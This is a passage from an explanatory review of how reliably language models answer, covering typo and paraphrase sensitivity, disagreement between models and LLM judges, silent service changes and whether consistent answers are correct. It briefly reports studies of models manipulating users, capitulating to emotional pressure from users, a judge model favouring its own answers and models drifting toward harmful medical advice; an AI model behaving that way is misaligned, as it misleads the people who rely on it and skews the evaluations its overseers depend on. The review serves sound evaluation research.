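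Some of the losses on a programming test were genuine errors, but the changes to the prompt were not harmless there, because a space that would only be a typo in an English word breaks a program when it falls inside a variable's name. When the prompt contained split words, models copied the splits into their code and wrote names such as "numbe r". Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37% to 1%.

### Typing errors, with and without reasoning

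In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning before answering helps a model notice and correct misspellings. They ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning effort set to "high". They put one error in 10% of the words, either replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. The four tests covered reading comprehension, everyday physics, text continuation and school arithmetic.

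| GPT-5.4 | No errors | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Typing errors from neighbouring keys lowered the model's score more with reasoning (14.7 points) than without it (9.3 points). Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. But each test had only 100 questions. If the four scores behind this comparison were independent, the difference of 5.4 points would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could have produced it. Comparing the scores question by question would be more precise. The scores were noisy enough that on one test, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 3 points higher with swapped letters than without errors.

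Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In the separate analysis by Romanou and colleagues, damaged words lowered Claude's score by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of models that use tools, found no close relationship between reasoning ability and resistance to noise, and reasoning models often tried to make sense of irrelevant material instead of ignoring it.

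A prompting method that loses more points can still have the higher final score. Swapped letters in the arithmetic problems lowered GPT-4o's score from 42% to 40% when it answered directly, and from 90% to 70% when it reasoned step by step. The loss was ten times as large with reasoning, but the model still solved many more of the misspelled problems that way.

Part of the loss in arithmetic comes from changes to the question itself. If an error turns 48 into 84, the problem still makes sense but has a different answer, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues examined problems that four open models had solved before letters or digits were swapped. When an error affected a number, 77% of the answers became wrong. When it did not, 33% still became wrong, so changed numbers do not explain the whole loss. Romanou and colleagues avoided such changes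 by keeping typing errors out of mathematical expressions.

The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs and what kind it is. In arithmetic problems with an added irrelevant sentence, errors in the relevant text lowered the four models' accuracy by 21 points, while errors in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5. Llama 3.3-70B solved 95% of the arithmetic problems when the text had no errors, 79% when letters were swapped, at least 91% when the text had character confusions typical of scanning, and at least 93% when words were replaced by others that sound the same. Inserting "um" or "you know" hardly affected the smaller models.

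These differences help explain why the French study described earlier found losses of less than 2 points from typing errors, while other studies report 10 or more. The language may also matter. Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in these letters reduced accuracy more than missing spaces did in models including Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and the large open model Qwen3-235B.

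Correcting typos in the prompt first can make results worse. Zhu and colleagues tried a spelling checker, which recovered some of the loss from neighbouring-key typos but increased the loss from swapped letters because it often chose the wrong word. When they had Llama 3.1-8B repair the prompt before answering, its reading comprehension score fell from 73% to 13% because the repair had rewritten parts of the passage that the model needed to answer the question.

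### The same program in different code

Computer programs allow a stricter test, because researchers can run two versions and check that they give the same output. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python programs. They then renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing what it did, for example by swapping one kind of loop for another or adding lines that never run.

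GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 99% of the original programs' outputs, but only about 76% with either new variable names or rewritten code. Gemini 3 Pro also started at 99%, but fell only to 98% with new variable names and 96% with rewritten code. These two leading models had the same score on the original test but differed by about 20 points on equivalent programs.

The cause of the drop in GPT-5.2's score is uncertain. The original programs come from a public benchmark, so the model may have seen some of them in training and remembered the answers. Its score also fell to 80% when Spiess and colleagues changed the programs' inputs, which changes the correct answers, so memorized ones would be wrong. The two models may also have done different amounts of reasoning, because they were run with each company's default settings.

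### Average scores and individual answers

Much of the disagreement about prompt sensitivity comes from measuring different things. Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and scores 74 after a rewording. Four of its answers are still correct, but the scoring program can no longer read them. Seven others change from right to wrong, and five change from wrong to right:

80 − 4 − 7 + 5 = 74

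Better scoring recovers the four unreadable answers and reduces the loss to two points, which is the kind of improvement Hua and colleagues sought. But 12 answers have still changed between right and wrong, which matters to the people who asked those questions. Some of the 12 might have changed even without rewording.

Averages often change little when prompts are paraphrased. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test in which models decide whether to deal first with a living being or an object. A language model reworded the 285 prompts, and judges rejected 23 of the new versions for not meeting the criteria for keeping the original content. On the other 262, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living being first.

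Comparisons between prompts can also hold when the wording changes. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), researchers varied the instructions in five steps, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and worded each step in three ways. On one task, the measured effect of moving along this scale was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 under the three wordings. On another it was 0.034, 0.031 and 0.029. The effect differed much more between tasks than between wordings, and the ranking of the models stayed the same across wordings.

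An effect based on one sentence is less secure. An earlier study found that emotional objections from a user unsettled a small Llama model much more than simple objections did (odds ratio 4), but it used only one sentence for each kind of objection. When the same researchers used five paraphrases of each in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the effect in that model disappeared. They concluded that the original result was due to the two sentences, not to emotional pressure. Their results for three other models held across the paraphrases.

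*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to search for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but produce a wrong answer. Stronger models made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but the search still found rewordings on which they failed. A model can be stable on average and still fail on its worst paraphrase, since small risks of error add up over many attempts.

Sadrieh measured how far the best wording depends on the item, using 11 tests and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The measure compares two gaps:

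interaction fraction = 1 − *G*/*L*

*G* is the gap between the average scores of the best and worst templates. *L* is the gap between the best and worst results on a single item, averaged over all items. Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly only with template A, two correctly only with template B, and gets the same result with both on the other two. Then *L* is 0.8 but *G* is only 0.4, so the interaction fraction is 50%. If A had been better on all eight questions where the results differ, *G* would also be 0.8 and the fraction would be zero.

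The fraction averaged 54%, as mentioned earlier. It was above 70% on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the continuation of a text, because a few templates worked badly for almost every item. The average fell from 57% to 53% between the smaller and larger Llama models, and from 66% to 41% between the two Qwen models.

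The 54% is a ratio of gaps, not a share of variance, so it can't be compared with the "half of the variance" in Brittlebench. Noise can also inflate it. If two equally good templates gave different answers to random questions, their averages would be almost the same and the ratio would be close to 100%. Sadrieh used greedy decoding, but that does not rule this out, because near-ties remain. The models were also small, and Sadrieh trained them for the experiment. Unreadable answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the result, since Sadrieh checked manually and found that the models kept to the expected format.

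This result limits what a developer can gain by searching for the best prompt. On HellaSwag, dropping the few bad templates would remove most of the problem. On ANLI, the template with the highest average would still be the wrong choice for many items, and the developer could not tell which ones without the correct answers.

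## Comparisons across models and versions

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model. They used transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which executives of large American companies answer analysts' questions. Seven models, each from a different developer, scored every transcript on thirteen measures, including sentiment, uncertainty, climate risk and integrity. All the models received the same definitions and scales and ran at temperature zero.

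The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.52. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, and another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall. The remaining 32.2% came mostly from models disagreeing about particular calls, but it also includes run-to-run variation because each model scored each call only once.

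The measures behind these averages differed widely. Differences between calls made up 74% of the variance for sentiment, 13% for integrity and only 4% for the "specificity ratio", which should have been the easiest measure to agree on. For that ratio, the models had to count specific items such as names, dates and sums of money, then divide by the number of words. The median count was 12 for OpenAI's model and 100 for Google's. The word totals were also wrong, ranging from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri used the true totals instead, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47, so much of the disagreement came from errors in counting words, which an ordinary program can do exactly.

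Other disagreements were about what counts as political risk. In one call, executives of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 for political risk, while Alibaba's Qwen scored it 0, even though its written justification mentioned the tariffs. A prompt that stated whether tariffs count might have resolved the disagreement. Agreement was slightly lower on calls where both models in a pair were relatively confident, so high confidence was not a sign that the models would agree.

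The choice of model also affected the conclusions. Boustanifar and Mansouri estimated how climate risk scores from seven models related to share price reactions. The estimates ranged from −0.4 to +0.2, and only Qwen's scores gave a statistically significant result. One significant result out of seven is weak evidence of a relationship, but a researcher who had used only Qwen would have seen only that result. For sentiment, all seven models gave significant positive estimates of varying size.

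### Why averaging fixes rankings better than levels

Suppose one model scores three calls 4, 5 and 6 for optimism, and another scores them 6, 7 and 8. The second model gives higher scores, but both rank the calls in the same order, as do the average scores of 5, 6 and 7. Adding another model that gives high scores would raise all three averages, so more calls could meet a cutoff such as "7 or more counts as optimistic".

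Suppose that one model scores the optimism of three calls as 4, 5 and 6, and a second scores them as 6, 5 and 4. Neither model scores higher overall, but they rank the calls in opposite orders, and averaging their scores gives 5 for every call. Adding more models might reveal an order that most of them share, provided their individual deviations from it tend to cancel out.

Generalizability theory, described earlier, has one coefficient for the order of the scores and another for their level. For the average of seven models, they are

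ranking: *G* = σ²(calls) / [σ²(calls) + σ²(rest)/7]

level: Φ = σ²(calls) / [σ²(calls) + σ²(generosity)/7 + σ²(rest)/7]

Generosity appears only in the second formula, because another researcher might choose seven different models.

| Measure | Variance due to calls | Reliability of ranking (*G*) | Reliability of level (Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Integrity | 13% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
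| Specificity ratio | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all thirteen | 34% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The coefficients for integrity imply that differences in how generously the models score make up about 58% of the variance, which is why averaging improves the reliability of the rankings much more than that of the levels. With 0.8 as the standard, the seven-model average gave reliable rankings on ten measures but reliable levels on only five. A researcher who only needs to rank companies can therefore ignore much of the disagreement between models, but it matters to one who applies a fixed threshold or compares scores with those in another study.

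Scores from newer models agree more closely, at least for one pair of developers. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the September 2026 successors of the OpenAI and Google models. The correlation between the OpenAI and Google scores rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio, from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity, and from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment.

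Juzek (2026) reports in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* that language models overuse certain words across model sizes, versions and families. Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini continue 100,000 English news sentences and compared roughly the first 12 words of each continuation with the original. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with similar meanings were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

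### Swapping the judge

An LLM judge can give a different verdict when it sees the same pair of replies again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good replies to 29 tasks, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a few tasks produced most of the changes. Yagubyan chose replies of similar quality, which made near-ties likely, so verdicts should be steadier when the replies differ more.

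Repetition helps with this problem. On average, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. But repetition does not make different judges agree, and the two judges' majority verdicts matched on only 76% of tasks. Yagubyan also reports that one judge favoured the reply shown first, but this is hard to interpret because the order was random and the paper uses "A" both for a particular reply and for whichever was shown first.

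*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman et al., 2026) tested whether swapping the judge changes a ranking. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and each model then judged all the answers. Three models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest model, tied for first when it was the judge, but the other four judges all ranked it last.

When one randomly chosen judge scored everything, the winner differed from the full panel's 51% of the time, but the top two models were almost tied. The published scores, averaged over the five judges, were about 8.75 for Gemini 3 Flash and 8.72 for GPT-5.2 on a ten-point scale. The rest of the ranking was steadier. Every judge except Qwen ranked the same three models above Llama, and Llama above Qwen.

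Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues also calculate that differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score when one judge scores one answer per question. Part of this variance arises because some judges give higher scores overall. Gemini gave the five models an average of about 9.0, while GPT-5.2 gave them about 7.6. Such differences matter little for rankings if the same judge scores every model. A ranking changes only when a judge favours some models over others, as Qwen did with its own answers.

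Their remedy is to rotate the judges. If a model answers each question five times, a different judge scores each answer. This requires no more judgments than having one judge score all five, and it reduced the share of changed winners from 51% to 20%. Rotation removed all such changes on MindEval, a test with 50 simulated mental health conversations, though four of the five judges had already produced the same ranking there. Both tests used the panel's own average as the standard, so rotation cannot correct a preference that all five judges share.

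### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Comparisons between versions of the same model became controversial in 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. The first version of the paper reported a sharp decline in GPT-4's performance, and many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

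In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" while the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, both versions were mostly guessing, and only the guess had changed. They also objected to the programming test, which counted code as a failure if the reply contained anything besides the program. The June version had added other text, and the test had not checked whether the code itself was correct. They argued that a model can have an ability without showing it in response to a particular prompt.

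Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Always guessing "prime" would have scored 50%, so the March version of GPT-4 must have been doing more than that.

The two results are compatible because the two tests used composite numbers of different difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and only about 5% of those lack such a factor. A model that spots small factors and calls every other number prime would do well on Chen and colleagues' revised test and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

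Most of the decline came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt, which asked it to reason step by step. The March version did so, but the June version usually gave only the answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of about 9 points instead of 33. Testing whether the June version had kept the ability would require a prompt that made it write out the steps again. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction between lost ability and changed behaviour is little comfort to users, because either can break a program that relies on the old behaviour.

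### Services that change under the same name

The two versions of GPT-4 had different labels, but a service can also change while its label stays the same. The developers' incident reports describe several such cases in which the model itself had not changed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. The first initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, that share rose to 16% in the worst hour. The second made unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply. The third sometimes excluded the most probable token.

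The effect on users depended on which company served the model. The share of misdirected Claude Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither cloud had the other two faults. Two research teams using the model through different companies in the same week could therefore have received answers of different quality.

Companies that serve a model with downloadable weights can differ even more, because each chooses its own hardware, number format and software. Some lower the precision of the weights to save money. Yuan and colleagues' experiments with different GPUs, described earlier, show that hardware and batch size alone can change long replies. But users can run the published weights themselves and compare the results with each company's service.

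The software around a model can also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies, which lowered performance by 3% in one test. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

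In August 2025, the router that chooses between GPT-5's models failed for part of a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result, Samaa TV reported.

Complaints do not always lead to such a clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains that OpenAI's programming team investigated reports that its Codex tool was getting worse and found a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour rather than one large problem. Users may also learn of a problem before anyone knows its cause. OpenAI's October 27 notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), listed the affected parts of the API but at first gave no explanation.

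### What an outside observer can infer

An outsider who gets different results on two dates cannot tell whether the weights, the system prompt, the serving software or the outsider's own program changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) provides an example. The study used a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 as an evaluator and measured how strongly the evaluator's preferences were linked to those of an agent that adapts to feedback. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June, although the procedure and version name were the same.

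The researchers conclude that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be run-to-run variation, but eight values of exactly zero could also come from a refusal, a constant reply or a program that could no longer read the evaluator's output. The raw replies would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Comparing several routes to the same model also narrows down the cause:

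| Observation | Likely location of the change |
|---|---|
| A product changes, but the dated model on the API does not | The product's system prompt, default settings or other software |
| One company's service changes, but others serving the same version do not | That company's hardware or serving software |
| A service with open weights differs from the observer's own copy | The service's number format, template or settings |
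| Old, saved replies receive new scores | The LLM judge or the scoring program |
| Every route changes at the same time | The observer's own program, or an update that reached all of them |

A dated version name makes these comparisons easier because, unlike an undated name, it normally rules out a planned change of weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same undated name, and that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

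Kaplan proposes a way to calibrate a fixed set of test prompts before using it to look for changes. The first step is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how large a difference arises by chance. The second step applies the prompts to models with known changes to find how large a change must be before the prompts detect it. For this step, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, increasing the share of harmful advice from none to all. If a later test finds nothing, the investigator can state how large a change it might have missed.

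This limit matters because many service faults affect only a few requests. If a fault lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on 16% of requests, average accuracy falls by 1.6 percentage points. A comparison of 1,000 independent answers before the fault with 1,000 after has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it would usually miss the drop. Anthropic's evaluations also failed to detect the problems users were reporting in 2025. Its routing made detection harder, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Someone testing from a single account might therefore have seen almost no faulty replies or a great many. Spreading requests over several accounts and times of day gives a better estimate of the share of faulty replies.

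Fixed prompts can also miss a change if the investigator always uses the same settings. One of Kaplan's models reasons before answering, and training it on data that was three-quarters harmful advice had no detectable effect on its answers. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. Anyone monitoring such a model should test it with reasoning on and off, where the service allows this.

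### When a version disappears

Researchers can't run any of these comparisons once a company withdraws the old version. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept dated versions for only a few months, which made research hard to reproduce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted about 14 months on Anthropic's own service, but publishing and checking an academic study can take longer.

If the original model is no longer available, a replication has to use a successor. If its results differ, nobody can tell from the new results alone whether the original study was wrong or the models differ. Others can use saved replies to check the scoring and the statistics, but not to test another wording or repeat a request. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights and the software.

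Before a model version becomes unavailable, researchers can run it and its successor on the same sample of their texts. Boustanifar and Mansouri's 250 calls allow this comparison, so anyone who repeats their study with the newer OpenAI and Google models knows roughly how much more closely the scores should agree.

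## Tests of whether stable answers are correct

A model can give the same wrong answer under every wording, and several models can agree on a wrong answer. In known-answer tests, researchers establish the correct answers without using the model, then count how many of the stable answers are right.

### Birth dates under 32 wordings

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked models for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia articles. They took 16 men and 16 women, some famous and some obscure, from each of four lists: people from Portland in Oregon, French people, Japanese people and Ethiopians. The basic prompt was an unfinished sentence, "Using the YYYY-MM-DD format, the precise date {name} was born is". They combined five optional changes to it:

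- "exact" instead of "precise"
- "day" instead of "date"
- "birth date of" instead of "was born"
- the format instruction after the name instead of at the start
- a small first letter instead of a capital

Each of the five changes can be present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 wordings. Jacomy and Borra tested seven models available in 2023 in nine set-ups, running one model with two prompt styles and another on two dates. That made 128 × 32 × 9 = 36,864 queries. They set the temperature to zero or 0.01, so deliberate sampling contributed almost nothing to the differences.

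For each person and set-up, they extracted the dates and calculated the Simpson index, described earlier, leaving out replies without a readable date. GPT-4 had the highest average, 70.5%. Consistency rose with fame, which they measured by views of the person's English Wikipedia page over five years. The correlation between the logarithm of the views and the index, averaged over all the set-ups, was 0.72. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reached an index of 80% for people with about 100,000 views, and an older version of GPT-3 reached it for people with about a million. This is probably because famous people's birth dates appear more often in the training text.

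GPT-4 gave the right date in 54.4% of its replies. When its dates for a person agreed perfectly, it was right 90.8% of the time. Fame may account for part of this improvement, since the people with perfect agreement were probably better known. The page views alone could also have supported a fair guess at which dates to trust.

Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people and was right about one of them. It almost always replied with a date, but it was no more consistent for famous people than for obscure ones. Its dates for Roman Tesfaye, a former first lady of Ethiopia, agreed perfectly but were far from the real one. FLAN-T5 was perfectly consistent for four people and never right, but only 1.2% of its replies contained a readable date, so its consistency may rest on very few replies.

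### Whether consistency rules out luck

Jacomy and Borra use these results to argue about when a model can be said to know something. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that this is not enough. Suppose a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, walks towards it and happens to find real water under a rock. The traveller's belief that there was water there was justified, but it was true only by chance, which philosophers call epistemic luck.

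Jacomy and Borra count any statement that a model asserts as true as a "belief", whether or not the model has a mind. They treat consistency as the justification for a belief. If every wording of a question produces the same date, they argue, we can reasonably rule out luck, so a correct date is knowledge. A correct date that only some wordings produce is luck. By this standard, GPT-4 knows that Steve Jobs was born on February 24, 1955. They add that models have no reliable knowledge of their own limits, because a model's stated certainty can vary as much as any other output.

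The argument rules out only luck that comes from the prompt's wording. Perfect consistency shows that the date does not depend on whether the prompt says "precise" or "exact", but the date may still have no connection to when the person was born. A consistent answer can be correct by coincidence, as the time on a stopped clock sometimes is.

Falcon gave only one correct date, and 19 wrong ones that were just as consistent. The correct date meets all of Jacomy and Borra's conditions, so they would have to say that Falcon knew it. It was probably not a blind guess, since a random date from one century has about a 1 in 36,500 chance of being right. Still, a user could not use consistency to tell it from the 19 wrong dates.

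Agreement is evidence of correctness only if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of being right, given agreement = odds beforehand × *P*(agreement | right) / *P*(agreement | wrong)

Suppose a model's usual answer is right for 60 of 100 people, and its dates agree perfectly for 50 of those 60 and for 5 of the other 40. Perfect agreement is then about 6.7 times as likely when the usual answer is right ((50/60) / (5/40)), so it raises the odds that the answer is right from 1.5 to 10, a probability of 91%. If the dates agreed just as often when the usual answer was wrong, the ratio would be 1 and agreement would be no evidence of correctness. Only a known-answer test can supply these two rates of agreement. GPT-4's record on such a test justifies trusting its consistent dates, but equally consistent dates from Falcon deserve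 almost no trust.

The argument is also too strict about inconsistent answers. If a model gives the correct date under 31 of 32 wordings and a wrong one under the other, its index is 94%, but the 31 correct dates were probably not all lucky guesses.

### When a model agrees with itself

Agreement between repeated replies is also only weak evidence that the answer is right on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 replies that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. They asked each question, taken from GPQA-Diamond or AIME, 50 times at a temperature of 1. Ding compared the share of replies that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was positive for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

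Agreement among replies was least informative about correctness for the largest model, GPT-4.1. At least 80% of its replies agreed on 77% of its GPQA results, but 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached this level of agreement on 62% of its results, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate overall. When the students asked GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

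Some of the agreement depended on an option's letter rather than its content, which repeating the original question fifty times could not reveal. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and checked whether the most common answer still had the same content. It did for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1-mini and 56% with GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and some of the errors may be mistakes in GPQA's answer key. But Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of newer Claude models, with ten replies to each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers.

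Agreement was more useful for saving money. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling once the replies to a question reached a consensus. This cut the number of replies by 60% without making the majority answers less accurate.

### Stable lists of genes

The gene-selection study mentioned earlier, *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of statistics comparing gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, the table listed the size of the difference and an adjusted p-value, which is lower when the evidence for a difference is stronger. The models had to select genes using only the table. Each model ran every task ten times at temperature zero.

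The scores below are Jaccard indices, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they have no genes in common.

| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of the top-20 task with one another | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 20 of 127 borderline genes with the reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
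| Genes with adjusted p-values from 0.05 to 0.10 with the reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Genes with adjusted p-values up to 0.05 with the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the top-20 task, all three models were perfectly repeatable, but their agreement with the reference ranged from none to complete. GPT-5.2's score of 0.14 means 5 of its 20 genes were on the reference list. Picking 20 of the 127 genes at random would include about three from that list.

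This task is a poor measure of correctness, however, because the prompt's instructions were to consider both the size of the difference and the p-value, but the reference ranked genes by p-value alone. Gemini's perfect score therefore suggests that it ignored the instruction to consider the size of the difference. GPT-5.2 may have scored badly because it gave more weight to that size, as the prompt allowed.

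The threshold tasks are a fairer test because each has only one right answer, which a line of code could find. For p-values from 0.05 to 0.10, the right answer was a list of 35 genes. Gemini's list contained all of them, but its score of 0.28 implies that it listed about 125 genes. It had probably returned all 127 genes with p-values up to 0.15. No gene had an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less, so the right answer to the strictest task was an empty list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored 1. Claude scored 0, presumably because it listed genes that did not qualify. The paper describes this score as a failure to recover the significant genes, although there were none to recover.

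In another ranking task, none of the 20 genes that Claude named in each run were in the table. Claude may have invented the names, or the table may not have reached it properly, and either problem could also explain its zeros on the other tasks. The study used only one data set, so the scores are weak evidence about which model is best at such work. They do show that a model can give the same answer in ten runs and still name genes that are not in the table.

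### Answers that should change but do not

*When Stability Fails* also compared two wordings of the top-20 task. Under one, the models had to balance the size of the difference against the p-value, and under the other they had to rank mainly by size. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 genes, Gemini's shared 3, and Claude's were identical. The lists should probably have differed, since the two prompts called for different rankings, although *When Stability Fails* treats the small overlap as sensitivity to wording. Claude's identical lists are therefore another sign that it was not using the table.

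In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson built a whole test from closely related questions with different answers. They wrote 60 templates for programming problems. One asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions, such as positions 1 and 8. Changing the positions changes the correct program but should barely change the difficulty. A model that has memorized one solution, or that overlooks the numbers, will fail on some versions.

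To check each reply, they ran the code on fixed test cases and then compared its output with that of a correct program on random inputs. They tested 22 models at two temperatures and collected 1.32 million replies. Three scores help to separate the possible causes of failure:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all replies that are correct.
- **Correctness potential** is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once.
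- **Consistent correctness** is the share that it answers correctly every time.

A model's failures are systematic if it solves positions 1 and 8 every time but never solves 100 and 200, but they may be due to chance if it sometimes solves each of the four.

All 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest, solved only some of the questions in certain groups. Setting the temperature to zero made some models more consistently correct but had little effect on accuracy. The models are now old, and current ones write far longer programs, so the failure rates are out of date. The design is still useful because changing the numbers produces new questions that a model cannot have memorized.

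Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a version that does not need the correct answers. They present two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both claims share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check exposes those 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and the check cannot distinguish them from correct answers.

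### Agreement between independent methods

Scientists trusted agreement between different methods long before language models existed. The biologist Richard Levins gave a well-known defence of the idea in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He pointed out that every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications, so a result may come from a simplification rather than from the biology. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to a similar result, he called it a "robust theorem".

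Levins's example of a robust result is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a wider range of conditions. He reached it with three models, one with a few distinct environments, one with a continuous range of environments and one that included genetics. In another simple model, a faster natural rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. Levins called this result fragile because adding outside predators to the equation can reverse it.

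In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to any independent ways of reaching a result, such as measuring with different instruments. He also warned that methods can seem independent when they are not.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that if one of a set of models is true, anything that all of them imply must also be true, but if all the models are false, their agreement may reflect only something they have in common. Bycroft (2010) notes in *Going Outside the Model* that they also objected that robustness had no proper definition. Lehtinen summarizes another of their objections, that deriving a result from different assumptions does not collect any new evidence about the world. Lehtinen accepts this for direct evidence, but replies that a model usually has many other results, and that evidence for those can support the robust one indirectly.

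The objection about evidence also applies to asking one language model for a person's birth date in 32 wordings. All 32 answers come from the same training, so the last one adds no information about when the person was born. It only shows how firmly the training fixed the answer. As with Lehtinen's reply, this indirectly supports the date if the model's firmly fixed answers have usually been right.

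A second language model can provide new evidence about whether an answer is correct, because its developer may have trained it on different text. But developers use much of the same public writing, so both models may have learned the same errors from it. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes, and researchers can measure how often that happens.

### How often models share mistakes

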